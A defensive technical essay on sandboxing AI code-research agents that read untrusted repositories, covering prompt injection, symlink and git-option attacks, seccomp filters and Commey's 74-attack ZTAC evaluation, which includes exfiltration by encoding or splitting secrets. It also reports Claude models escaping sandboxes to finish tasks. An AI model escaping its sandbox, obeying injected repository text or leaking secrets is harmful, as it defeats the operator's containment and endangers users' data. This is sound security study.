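# Layered sandboxing for AI agents that read untrusted code repositories

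## What can go wrong when an agent reads a stranger's repository?

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits a program's access to the machine it runs on. Programmers have long used sandboxes to open untrusted documents and run untrusted code, and they now use them for AI agents too. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses operations to run and reads the results. A code-research agent, one of the simpler kinds, takes a user's question about a repository (a project's files and the history of changes to them) and searches and reads the repository until it can answer. Often the user doesn't know who wrote the repository, so everything in it, including the commit messages, is input from a stranger.

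The model only produces text. To act, it outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "search these files for this word". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then outputs another tool call or writes its answer.

Ordinary software depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program can calculate in its own memory without the kernel's help, but to open a file, start another program or send data over the network, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Most ways of confining a program on Linux change which system calls the kernel accepts or what the program finds when it makes one.

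A container is a group of processes, or running programs, to which the kernel gives a separate file tree, list of processes and, usually, network, so that from the inside it looks like a separate machine. Its processes normally share a kernel with everything else on the host, the machine the sandbox is meant to protect. A flaw in that kernel can therefore give a process in the container full control of the host.

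### Megasthenes and one harmless question

Megasthenes is an open-source TypeScript library from the software company nilenso for building code-research agents. *Sandboxing Megasthenes*, a nilenso blog post from June 2026, describes a design with two parts, a client and a worker. The client runs on the host as part of the user's application and drives the loop with the model. The worker, a web server inside the sandbox, clones repositories (downloads them with their history) and runs the tools. The client can reach the worker only through a narrow set of HTTP requests.

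*Getting Started*, the introductory guide to nilenso's project, includes the sample question "How are the tests structured?" To ask it, the application first opens a session, specifying the repository's address, the model and a limit on the number of rounds (20 in the guide's example). The client passes the address to the worker, which clones the repository into the sandbox. Cloning needs the network, but the searching and reading that follow do not.

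The client then sends the question to the model, which typically runs on a provider's servers. Suppose the model replies with a tool call to list the files with "test" in their names. The client forwards the call to the worker, which checks it and starts fd, a file-finding program. fd runs in a restricted environment where it can see the repository's worktree (the checked-out files) but cannot use the network. The worker returns the list, the client adds it to the conversation, and the model gets another turn. In the next round, the model might request a text search with ripgrep or a look through the history with git. After some rounds, the model writes an answer, and the client delivers it with references to the source files and a record of every tool call.

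The sandbox holds the tools, and the model's loop runs outside it. The model can touch the repository only through the worker, and the API key for the model can stay with the client. In May 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published an account of its own sandboxes, *How we contain Claude across products*. It gives the general rule that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. Anthropic later adopted the same split for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork. Cowork at first ran the whole loop inside a virtual machine, and any failure while that machine started up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out, kept code execution inside, and judged the loss of security minimal.

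These protections apply only if someone turns on sandbox mode. nilenso advises using it in production and for untrusted repositories. The quick-start example, however, leaves it off and relies on the copies of git, ripgrep and fd installed on the user's machine, so a developer who follows that example with an unknown repository has no sandbox.

### A misled model, a compromised tool, a compromised worker

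In the mildest case, the attacker writes text into the repository, perhaps in a README or a code comment, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require running any of the attacker's code. Anthropic gives the example of a poisoned README that a GitHub connector loads into the model's context, even though the connector has passed its malware checks. If the injection works, the attacker gains some influence over the model's tool calls and their arguments.

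An attacker who misleads the model can do more harm when its tools allow more. The attacker would like the model to read the host's files, especially those that hold passwords and keys, or to open another repository that the same worker cloned earlier for somebody else. Failing that, the attacker can waste computing time with enormous searches or plant a false answer. But the tools still work as designed, so a misled model can request the wrong search from ripgrep but cannot change how ripgrep works. Checks on which commands and paths a tool call may contain therefore still apply if they are written correctly, which has often proved harder than it looks.

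A model can also misbehave without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers pre-release tests, describes how an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It makes little difference to the worker whether a bad request began with a hostile README or a model too eager to finish its task.

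An attacker can also compromise a tool the agent uses, even when the model has made no mistake. Git, ripgrep and fd all process bytes that a stranger chose. If one of them has a flaw in how it reads a file, a crafted file could make it run the attacker's instructions, and an innocent question can be enough to get that file opened. Some flaws are simpler than memory errors. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of such flaws in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the most direct case, a settings file in the repository could define a command that ran at startup, before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read the project's configuration only after the user accepts.

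Once the attacker's code runs in a tool's process, the earlier checks no longer constrain it. The worker approved only a search for the word "test", but the process can now make any system call that the kernel will accept. The attacker still wants the host's files and secrets, but can also go after resources that no tool offers. With a network connection, the attacker could send stolen files out or probe other machines on the operator's network. Processor time is also worth stealing, and nilenso leaves limits on processor and memory use to the operator. Any effective restriction has to come from outside the process, so the kernel or something in front of it must block the attacker's system calls.

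An attacker gains more by compromising the worker than by compromising any one tool. The worker can hold clones of many repositories at once, and it needs network access to clone them and credentials if they are private. It also handles a stranger's data during cloning, before nilenso's network denial begins. Because the worker starts the tools and sets up their restrictions, an attacker who runs code in the worker can start tools without those restrictions. Only the container and gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, then separate the attacker from the host.

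An attacker can also abuse the worker without compromising it. The worker can require a secret token with each request, but the token is optional. nilenso's *Sandboxed Execution*, a page of the project's documentation, warns that if the worker doesn't require one, anyone who can reach its port can clone repositories, run tools and delete data. nilenso treats that as acceptable when the worker accepts connections only from its own machine, and recommends the token when others can reach it over a network.

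### Why defences in the model are not enough

Developers train models to ignore instructions buried in what they read, and the training works fairly well. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a prompt-injection test from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could learn from their failures, they succeeded in about 5–6% of cases.

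Later models have mostly been tested on a different Gray Swan benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The measured success rate of prompt injection depends on the set of attacks used as well as the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) reported that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of getting through to Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.3% in the coding scenarios, but Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The September test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were on.

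The same system card reports a harsher test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Adding probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them reduced this to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

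Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, which is fair because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target. A cybersecurity classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests, and none of the attacks on those worked. That is impressive, but the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so they are not a random sample.

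Anthropic has published newer results since the September figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with a system card that also covers prompt injection, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in a review of it, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The trend for the best models is good, but Megasthenes works with models from many providers, and the guide's own example uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which predates all of these models. The sandbox's designer therefore has to allow for the weakest model that a user might plug in.

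Even a very low attack success rate is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can publish one repository and wait for any number of agents to read it. Anthropic makes the same point about email, where an attacker can send one message with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes and doesn't need it to work on any particular recipient.

People disagree about whether better training could ever bring the rate to zero. Schneier on Security says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter objected that the paper cited for this claim is about jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems reasonable, but nobody yet offers operators of code-research agents a model built that way, and current models take in the user's question and the stranger's README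 as one stream of text.

The other obvious remedy is to ask a person to approve each action. Claude Code began that way, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts. Anthropic worries that people pay less attention the more prompts they see, though the figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. It has since built an automatic mode, now the default in Claude Code, in which a classifier makes many of these decisions. According to the May figures, the classifier misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop. With Megasthenes, there may also be nobody to ask, because it is a library that other programs call.

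More fundamentally, these defences do not help with two of the three cases. Even a model that resisted every injection would not protect against a flaw in git or a compromised worker.

### The four layers

nilenso's answer is to assume that the model will sooner or later do something unintended, and to put several barriers between it and the host. The blog post lists four.

| Layer | What it restricts |
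|---|---|
| Checks in the application | Which tools the model can call and with what arguments, so that each call stays within one repository |
| seccomp, a Linux filter on system calls | Which requests a tool can make to the kernel; after the clone, none that use the network |
| bubblewrap and Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of the machine | Which files and processes a tool can see; of the repositories, only the worktree it needs |
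| A container with gVisor | How directly anything in the sandbox, the worker included, can reach the host's kernel |

The project's documentation also lists four layers, but not the same four: the container, bubblewrap, seccomp and namespaces. The list omits the application's checks, and gVisor appears only among the things to install. The list counts bubblewrap and namespaces separately, although bubblewrap works by creating namespaces. The documentation also says that bubblewrap cuts off the network, while the blog post attributes this to seccomp.

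## How do checks in the application limit a tool call, and where do they fail?

The first layer is ordinary code in the worker that inspects a tool call before any tool runs. The worker has to decide which repository a call may touch because it has a record of which user and question the call belongs to, which the kernel lacks when it receives a request to open a file. The lower layers can only enforce the worker's decision.

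The nilenso blog post covers this layer in one sentence. Neither the post nor the documentation lists the individual checks, but the usual techniques are well known.

### A few narrow tools instead of a shell

Many coding agents can use a shell, a program that runs text as commands. A shell lets an agent do almost anything, and its input is very hard to check because a little punctuation can turn one command into two. The introductory guide from nilenso lists code search, file reading and git operations as the model's tools, but doesn't include a general way to run commands.

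A narrow tool can have typed arguments. A search tool might take a text pattern, a directory and a maximum number of results, and the worker can reject a call if the maximum isn't a number or if the call contains a field that the tool doesn't define. The worker then builds the command itself, with the program and options fixed in advance and the model's values inserted only where the command expects values. It starts the program directly, without a shell, so any shell punctuation in the pattern is treated as part of the search pattern. Values that begin with a dash need extra care because the program might read them as options, but most command-line programs accept a separator after which nothing counts as an option.

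The worker joins the requested path to the worktree directory and refuses any path that ends up outside it. Most of the problems start with this check, even though it seems simple.

Limits on output and time protect the service more than the host's secrets. A search that matches every line of a large project could return more text than fits in the model's context window. The question then fails with an error listed in nilenso's *Observability*, the documentation page on tracing. Megasthenes summarises long conversations automatically, but apparently only once per question, before the model's first round, which is too early to help when a single question produces too much output. Capping each tool's output is a simpler remedy. The example in nilenso's *Configuration* sets a two-minute limit on each request to the worker.

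A refused call doesn't end the session. The model receives the error and can try again, up to the limit on rounds. This helps when the model has mistyped a path, but it also lets a misled model rephrase a bad request, so a check has to hold against many variants. An operator can look for such attempts afterwards in the traces, which include the arguments and result of every tool call, but Megasthenes records no traces until the operator connects a tracing system.

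nilenso puts the validation in the worker and not in the client, which seems right. A check in the client would do nothing about a request that never went through the client.

### Access to the worker

The worker's secret token is meant to stop such requests. If the operator sets one, the client attaches it to every request. nilenso seems to have added the token later, since its older sandbox guide, apparently for the same project under the name Ask Forge, doesn't mention one.

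The token shows only that the sender knows the secret. The client adds a valid token to every request, including those from a misled model. The documentation describes a single secret for the whole interface, so anyone who has it can use every operation the worker offers. Anyone who can read an unencrypted connection can copy the token from a request, so an operator who runs the worker on another machine also needs encryption.

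nilenso's exception for workers that accept only local connections conflicts with the advice of Anthropic, which tells developers to treat such connections like requests from the internet. Anthropic has the better argument here. Any program on the machine can normally connect to a local port, including programs that another user or another agent started, and setting the token takes one line in a configuration file.

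### Names and objects

Validation can fail even when every request comes from the right client. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) examined published exploits against coding agents and found that many share one cause. A check approves a name, such as a path or a command line, and a later step turns the name into an object, such as the file the kernel opens. The check gives little protection if the attacker can choose which object the name leads to.

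Git branches are a harmless example, because a name like "main" refers to a different commit whenever somebody adds to the branch. When Megasthenes prepares a repository locally, it has git resolve the requested branch, tag or commit to one specific commit before it creates the worktree, as nilenso documents. Later changes to the branch on the server therefore don't affect the files that the model reads.

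File paths need the same treatment because of symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file, and a program that opens the link normally gets the other file. Git stores symbolic links, so a stranger can put one in a repository. Suppose the worker checks only the text of a path, rejecting absolute paths and any path that uses `..` to reach the parent directory. The path of a link inside the worktree can pass this check even if the link leads to another user's clone.

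Commey cites a flaw that affected six coding assistants. A file in the project was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory, so when the assistants wrote to the link, they changed a file outside the project. Asking the user for approval didn't help much, because the dialogs showed the link's name instead of the file that would change.

The defence is to resolve any links in a path before checking it. Anthropic draws the same lesson from Claude Cowork, which gives the model access to folders the user selects. If the software validates a path before resolving its links, a link inside an allowed folder can lead outside it.

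Resolving symbolic links does not catch every alias. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no original path to resolve it to. Commey's system counts a file's names and asks a human before reading one that has several. Letter case causes a similar problem on macOS, where ".env" and ".ENV" open the same file by default. Both problems matter less for Megasthenes. Git does not store hard links, so an ordinary clone over the network can't deliver one, and the worker runs on Linux, where file systems usually distinguish case.

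Even if an application resolves a path correctly, it may open a different file from the one it checked. Checking and opening the path take separate system calls, and another process could replace a directory with a symbolic link between them. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw and have known about it in file systems for decades.

Commey's system avoids this problem by opening the resolved path one component at a time, starting from the project's directory, instead of passing the kernel a complete path. At each step, it prevents the kernel from following a symbolic link. Legitimate links still work because the system has already replaced them with the real path. Before reading, it also compares the file's inode number, which the kernel uses to identify the file, with the number it recorded during the check. If somebody has swapped something in the meantime, the read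 fails.

To exploit the gap, an attacker needs a process running at the right moment. A misled model that can only search and read has no obvious way to start one, but a compromised tool could leave one behind. Commey therefore also forbids the programs the system starts from creating further processes, so that none keeps running after the request ends.

This way of opening files only works for files that the worker opens itself, and ripgrep, fd and git open their own. By default, ripgrep and fd don't follow links they find while searching a directory. That helps, but it makes the worker depend on another program's behaviour. Commey generates a sandbox for each program from the same rules that govern direct requests, while Megasthenes relies on bubblewrap to restrict these programs.

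### Options and configuration that change what git does

A command's effect depends on all of its arguments. An allowlist might permit a git command that displays a commit, on the grounds that it only reads. But some of git's read-only commands have options that write their output to a file, read files outside the repository or start another program. Commey cites flaws in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI that let options of approved read-only commands run code or write files. Other search tools also have such options. fd can run a command on each file it finds, and ripgrep can pass files through another program before searching them.

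Commey's system requires the git subcommand to come first, which excludes the global options that git accepts before it. It then refuses 14 options that write files, run programs or select another repository, along with the shortened forms that git accepts for long options. Someone has to revise this list of forbidden options when git gains a new one. A worker with narrow tools can do better by writing all the options itself instead of accepting any from the model. Commey says no check on the arguments is enough for interpreters such as Python, because they will run any program they receive.

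Fixing a git command's arguments does not control git's configuration. Git reads settings from files, and some settings name programs for git to run: hooks that run at events such as a commit, monitors that watch for changed files, and filters that convert files as git stores them or checks them out. An ordinary git command can therefore run a program that appears nowhere on its command line, which the worker could miss even if it checked every argument correctly.

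An ordinary clone doesn't copy the configuration or hooks of the repository it came from, though cloning has had flaws of its own. But a stranger's project can contain a directory that git treats as a separate repository, with its own configuration. This can happen because, unless a repository is specified, git searches for one starting in the current directory and recognises it by a few characteristic files, whatever the directory's name. GitHub's Copilot CLI had a flaw of this kind.

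Commey's system tells git which repository and worktree to use, so git doesn't search for one. It disables git's machine-wide and user configuration, and pins 14 settings to override the repository's own. These settings turn off hooks, file monitors, credential helpers and every protocol except local file access. For commands that show changes, the system adds options that stop git from running outside programs to compare or convert files.

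The system can't override some settings, mainly filters, because the repository chooses their names and the system can't know them in advance. For these, it relies on the sandbox around git, where the kernel blocks any program from outside git's own toolchain from starting.

nilenso's documentation does not mention whether the worker pins any of git's settings or specifies the repository explicitly. Megasthenes has one advantage over a coding agent here: none of its listed tools edits files, so a misled model has no direct way to change git's configuration after the clone. A compromised process might.

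### Settings that Claude Code read too early

A correct check can also come too late. In Claude Code, a repository's settings file could run a command before the developer had answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" In Anthropic's example, the developer had cloned the repository only to review someone's proposed change. In the other reported flaws, Claude Code also processed input from the folder before anyone had agreed to trust it.

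Anthropic's fix delays both parsing and running the project's configuration until the developer approves. Parsing has to wait too because reading a hostile file exposes the parser to attack. The developer may well click "yes" without having looked at the settings file.

Megasthenes may have no user to ask, so the safest rule for its worker is never to take settings from the repository. By default, however, ripgrep and fd skip files that match the repository's own ignore files, so a stranger can hide code from a search without running anything. This doesn't endanger the host, but it may give the user a wrong answer. An option turns this behaviour off, but the search then includes generated files as well.

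### Commey's test with 74 attacks

Commey built and attacked a prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), to find out how much better it is to check objects than names. In ZTAC, the agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox in which it cannot read the project's contents, use the network or start programs. It can only send signed requests to a broker, a trusted program outside the cell. The broker works out which file, command or network address a request actually concerns, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a human reviewer.

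Commey assumed that the attacker already controls the agent completely and used scripts instead of a model to make the requests, so the results don't depend on how often prompt injection works. The test project was a small Python program with a fake password and access key. Outside the project, Commey set up a second agent's private workspace, a home directory with an SSH key, and local servers that recorded all the traffic they received.

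Every secret was a unique string, so Commey could recognise it anywhere. After each attack, a separate test checked whether it had succeeded, without relying on the broker's own report. For example, the test looked for the secret in a server's log or for a change in a file outside the project.

Commey ran the same attacks against simpler designs. With no defence, all 74 succeeded. The allowlist accepted only relative paths without "..", a fixed set of git subcommands and approved network hosts. The next design added a command sandbox modelled on those in current coding agents. Programs in the sandbox could read any file but could write only to the project and a temporary directory, and they had no network access.

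| Kind of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the allowlist | Succeeded with a command sandbox added | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files that other programs run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
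| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The totals are a bit unfair to the simpler designs. The last three kinds of attack target signatures, approvals and a confined agent process, which the allowlist and the command sandbox don't have, so both automatically fail all 21 of those attacks. The gap is still very large without them: the allowlist fails 45 of the remaining 53, the command sandbox 35 and ZTAC 2.

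The allowlist stopped attacks that used an openly forbidden path, such as an absolute path to the SSH key. It failed when the path looked permitted but led to a forbidden file. It also allowed Python. Of the 21 attacks that worked by running programs, 14 used Python, and all 14 succeeded. A misled model can't carry out these attacks if the agent has no interpreter among its tools, which is probably the best argument for a small set of tools.

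The command sandbox result isn't a forecast for Megasthenes either, because Commey's version let programs read files anywhere and left the agent itself unconfined, whereas nilenso designed the stack's bubblewrap layer to hide everything except the worktree a tool needs.

Both successful attacks on ZTAC sent out a secret that the agent was allowed to read, through a network address it was allowed to use. One encoded the secret and the other split it in two, so the broker's search for recognisable keys missed both. Commey regards preventing such leaks as beyond what ZTAC can guarantee and included the attacks to show this limit.

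The 14 attacks held for review count as contained only if the reviewer refuses them. ZTAC helps by showing the reviewer the real file instead of the alias, but Commey did not study how carefully people review, and Claude Code's users approved nearly everything. Megasthenes would probably have to refuse these requests instead of holding them, which could be acceptable for an agent that only reads.

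The suite also included the mechanisms of ten incidents that others disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including the link, option and configuration flaws described above. All ten succeeded against the allowlist. The command sandbox stopped four, but the other six got past it by working through a file inside the project or writing through a symbolic link. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced the mechanisms in the test environment and didn't run the affected products.

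#### Which defences mattered

Commey then removed ZTAC's defences, one or two at a time. Five more attacks succeeded when the broker checked the requested name instead of the resolved file, three more without authentication, and two more without protection against repeated requests. Each ZTAC request carries a signature over its contents, a time and a number that the broker accepts only once. Megasthenes's token provides less protection, but less is needed when one application talks to one worker.

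The results for git show why it helps to combine an application check with a kernel sandbox. Removing the broker's git checks let one more attack succeed, removing the sandbox around the programs let two succeed, and removing both let five succeed. Each layer therefore stopped something the other missed, and either layer alone was enough to stop two of the attacks. The attack that swaps a directory during a read failed in all ten trials when Commey removed either the careful opening of files or the ban on new processes, but succeeded in all ten when both were removed.

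A check in the application is useful only if requests have to go through it. Without the cell, ten attacks bypassed the broker, and all ten succeeded. The broker still stopped or held everything else it had stopped or held before.

#### What ZTAC costs, and what the test leaves open

Strict checks also block some harmless operations. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight requests for approval, while the simpler designs completed all 46. The three failures were a Python script that started another program, the creation of a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages for one project), and a script that read a protected settings file. In a test of longer tasks, ZTAC finished four of seven. The missing operations would annoy a programmer, but a code-research agent needs none of them. The delay was small, at about 4 milliseconds for a request that did nothing and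 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds more for the programs Commey measured.

These figures call for caution because Commey wrote the system, the attacks and the tests. Commey also added new attacks to the suite after finding flaws in ZTAC, so the final version had already been repaired against them. Two successes in 74 attempts show that ZTAC handles the attacks Commey knew about, but not how often a new attack would work. Commey admits that the suite is incomplete and that extending it kept turning up new aliases.

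ZTAC is also quite different from the stack in Megasthenes. The prototype runs on macOS and uses its built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, so the test involved neither seccomp nor gVisor. Commey didn't try to break out of Seatbelt itself. A simple client sent the requests, rather than an existing agent. Commey sketches how the cell could work on Linux but has not built a Linux version of the sandbox for programs. The obvious candidate is Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files. Landlock can grant access to a directory but cannot then exclude particular files inside it, so ZTAC's file rules would need another mechanism.

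### Eight flaws in ZTAC itself

The most persuasive part of Commey's paper may be its list of eight flaws in ZTAC. Commey found them while writing the attacks and reviewing the code, and fixed them before the final evaluation.

| Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|
| An approval covered the wording of a request, so it stayed valid after the approved name led to another file | Tie the approval to the file itself |
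| A commit could include changes that the agent had added after the review | Tie the approval to the state of the repository |
| The code that opened files refused a symbolic link only in the last part of the path | Refuse links in every part, and let no program leave a process behind |
| A rule protected the files in a directory but not the directory's name, so a program could get around it by renaming | Protect the directory as well |
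| A new file with different capital letters in its name matched no rule | Ignore letter case when matching |
| A setting meant to turn off outside comparison programs broke git's ordinary display of changes | Use git's own option for this |
| A file's name could alter the sandbox rules that ZTAC generated from it | Treat the name strictly as data, and refuse control characters |
| A program could read a protected file through a hard link, although the broker would have held the same read | Start no program while the project contains a file with several names |

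Seven of the eight flaws involve a gap between names and objects, which Commey had designed ZTAC specifically to close. Each of the seven was in a check that the design treated as internal. The other flaw, the broken display, is unrelated to that gap. Commey's earlier attacks had not exposed any of the eight.

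## How does seccomp cut off the network, and what can it not see?

An attacker who takes over ripgrep has bypassed the application's checks but still has to go through the kernel to open a network connection. In nilenso's second layer, a seccomp filter makes the kernel block the attempt.

According to Kerrisk's *System Programming for Linux Containers* (2023), Linux has about 400 system calls. Most programs use only a small fraction of them, but a compromised process can try them all, and any of them may lead to a flaw in the kernel. So besides removing abilities such as networking, a filter shrinks the attack surface, meaning the interfaces through which hostile code could reach a flaw.

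The first version of seccomp, from 2005, allowed a process only four system calls: read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. The process could still do calculations, but it couldn't open a file. Since 2012, programs have been able to supply their own filters, and Chrome, Firefox and Docker all do.

### What a filter receives and returns

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs every time the process makes a system call. Developers write it in BPF, a simple instruction language created in 1992 to select network packets. BPF's jumps only go forward, so a filter always finishes. The filter also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can't allow three connections and refuse the fourth.

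According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the kernel gives the filter the system call number, the processor architecture whose calling convention the program used, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. The filter then returns an action. "Allow" lets the call go ahead, and "log" does the same but records it. "Error" skips the call and gives the program an error code specified by the filter. "Kill" ends the process. "Notify" pauses the process and lets another program, the supervisor, decide.

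Child processes inherit the filter, and a process keeps it when it switches to running a different program. Nobody can remove an installed filter. A process may be able to add more, but the kernel then runs all of them and applies the strictest result, so a compromised tool cannot loosen its restrictions.

A process must set an attribute called no_new_privs before it can install a filter, unless it already has a powerful administrative privilege. Some Linux programs, such as sudo, run with more privileges than the user who starts them. Without this rule, a user could install a filter that skips the call such a program makes to give up its privileges, but reports that the call succeeded. The program would then keep its privileges and carry on as if it had dropped them. Once no_new_privs is set, the kernel grants no extra privileges to any program the process starts later, and this setting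 is permanent too.

### A filter for a search tool

To use the network, a program first asks the kernel for a socket, the endpoint through which it will send and receive. A process that has no sockets and can't create any is therefore cut off. nilenso's post doesn't list the calls that the Megasthenes filter blocks, but a filter for ripgrep on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine could be as short as this:

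```
for every system call:
    if the architecture is not x86-64:        kill the process
    if the call number is an x32 number:      kill the process
    if the call is socket:                    return "permission denied"
    if the call is io_uring_setup:            return "permission denied"
    otherwise:                                allow
```

The worker starts a child process, which sets no_new_privs, installs the filter and then switches to running ripgrep. When ripgrep opens a file, reads it or prints a match, the call reaches the filter's last line, which allows it, and the kernel carries it out. If an attacker takes over ripgrep and asks for a socket, the kernel returns an error. Starting another program doesn't help the attacker, because that program inherits the same filter.

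The first two lines are needed because the same number can mean different calls. A 64-bit kernel often also accepts calls in the older 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering by number without checking the architecture as the biggest pitfall. The second line deals with x32, a rarely used variant that reports the same architecture as ordinary 64-bit programs but adds a marker to each call number. A filter that checks only for the ordinary `socket` number would miss the marked one.

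Returning an error is less disruptive than killing the process. For example, some C library functions try to contact a local service when they look up a user's name, and a program can usually carry on if that fails.

A filter can also refuse only certain kinds of socket, because the first argument of `socket` is a plain number that identifies the kind. Emily (2026) posted such a rule to an open-source security mailing list. It refuses `socket` and `socketpair` when that argument is 38, the number for the kernel's cryptography interface, and returns the error "address family not supported". Docker needs this precision because containers run many different programs. A search tool needs no sockets, so refusing every kind is simpler. This also prevents the tool from opening a local socket and using another program on the machine to do what the tool can't.

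### Listing forbidden calls or permitted ones

The filter above lists what it forbids and allows everything else. *seccomp(2)* recommends listing what is allowed instead, wherever possible. Kernel developers keep adding system calls, so a list of forbidden calls has to be updated whenever they add a dangerous one. A program may also be able to express a forbidden request in a form the list doesn't contain, as the x32 numbers show.

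Docker's default seccomp profile, which applies to ordinary containers, is an allowlist. Docker says it blocks "around 44 system calls out of 300+" and describes it as moderately protective. That figure dates from February 2016 or earlier, and the current page's table of significant blocked calls has 55 entries, some of which, such as `clone`, Docker blocks only in certain forms. The profile leaves most of the kernel's interface open, including ordinary network sockets, which most containers need, so it can't replace a filter made for one tool.

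Some developers prefer a list of forbidden system calls to a list of allowed ones. Rustbox's *Seccomp Filtering*, the documentation of a small sandbox project, explains that Python makes more than 100 different system calls while importing one basic module, and that Java's calls change between minor versions. An allowlist would break whenever somebody upgraded a language. A denylist is therefore a sensible choice for a sandbox that has to run whatever its users write.

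Megasthenes has a much easier job, because it runs a few known programs. A developer could run ripgrep, fd and git on many repositories with the "log" action, collect the calls they make, and permit only those. The list would still need some maintenance, because a library update can break a filter even if the program hasn't changed. In version 2.26, for example, the GNU C library began to use `openat` whenever a program called its `open` function. Testing can also easily miss calls that a tool makes only in rare situations. An allowlist still seems the better choice here, because a missing entry causes a failed search, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden calls may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

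### File names and other data in memory

According to the Linux kernel documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." The most important limit is that the filter can't follow pointers. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer to the file's name, which is the address in the program's memory where the name begins. The filter receives this address as a number but can't read the name stored there.

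The kernel's developers deliberately kept filters from reading the file name. If a filter could read it, another thread of the same program could change the name after the filter had approved it and before the kernel used it. This is the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that Commey's careful file opening guards against. A filter can still distinguish opening a file for reading from opening it for writing, because a plain number specifies that, but it can't distinguish a source file from an SSH key. Something else has to control which files a tool can open, and in Megasthenes that's bubblewrap.

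Docker ran into the same limit in 2026, with sockets instead of files. On April 29, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography interface that let an unprivileged user change the data every process on the host got when reading a file. An attacker needed only a type of socket that Docker's default profile allowed. Docker (2026) first blocked that type of socket. But 32-bit programs use an older Linux call, `socketcall`, for all socket operations, and it keeps its arguments in memory behind a pointer. A filter can't check which type of socket such a program is requesting, so Docker blocked `socketcall` completely.

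That broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some games and everything written in Go for 32-bit Intel processors. In the next release, Docker removed the block and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check at the point where the kernel actually creates the socket. By then it no longer matters which call the program used. On hosts with neither system, the older route stayed open until the operator updated the kernel, which Docker calls the real fix. (The documentation of the default profile still lists `socketcall` as blocked.)

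The short filter for ripgrep would have protected against Copy Fail better than Docker's profile, even before anyone knew about the flaw. It refuses every new socket and kills any program that uses the 32-bit system call convention, so a compromised search tool couldn't have reached the flaw. Docker couldn't apply the same rules without breaking its users' software.

A filter can also refuse a whole call when the part that matters is in memory, where the filter can't read it. evalbox, a small sandbox library, does this with `clone3`, a newer call for starting processes. To stop programs from creating namespaces, evalbox blocks `clone3`, which keeps the relevant options behind a pointer, and inspects the older `clone`, which passes them as a number.

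### Connections that are already open

Blocking the `socket` call does not affect sockets a process already has. A program that inherits an open connection can keep using it with the same read and write calls it uses for files, and a filter that blocked those calls would make the tool useless.

Some administrators rely on passing in sockets that are already open. Red Hat describes a container that serves the internet with its own network switched off. This works because systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, opens the socket first and passes it to the container. Systemd's setting for restricting kinds of sockets covers only the `socket` call, so it doesn't affect sockets passed in this way.

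The worker in Megasthenes is a web server that holds open connections to its client. If a tool accidentally inherited one and was compromised, it might be able to read another user's request or send a reply in the worker's name. The standard fix is to mark the connections so that the kernel closes them whenever the worker starts another program, and to give each tool only its input, output and error streams. Programming languages often do this by default, but it is worth testing because the filter won't detect an inherited connection.

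### io_uring

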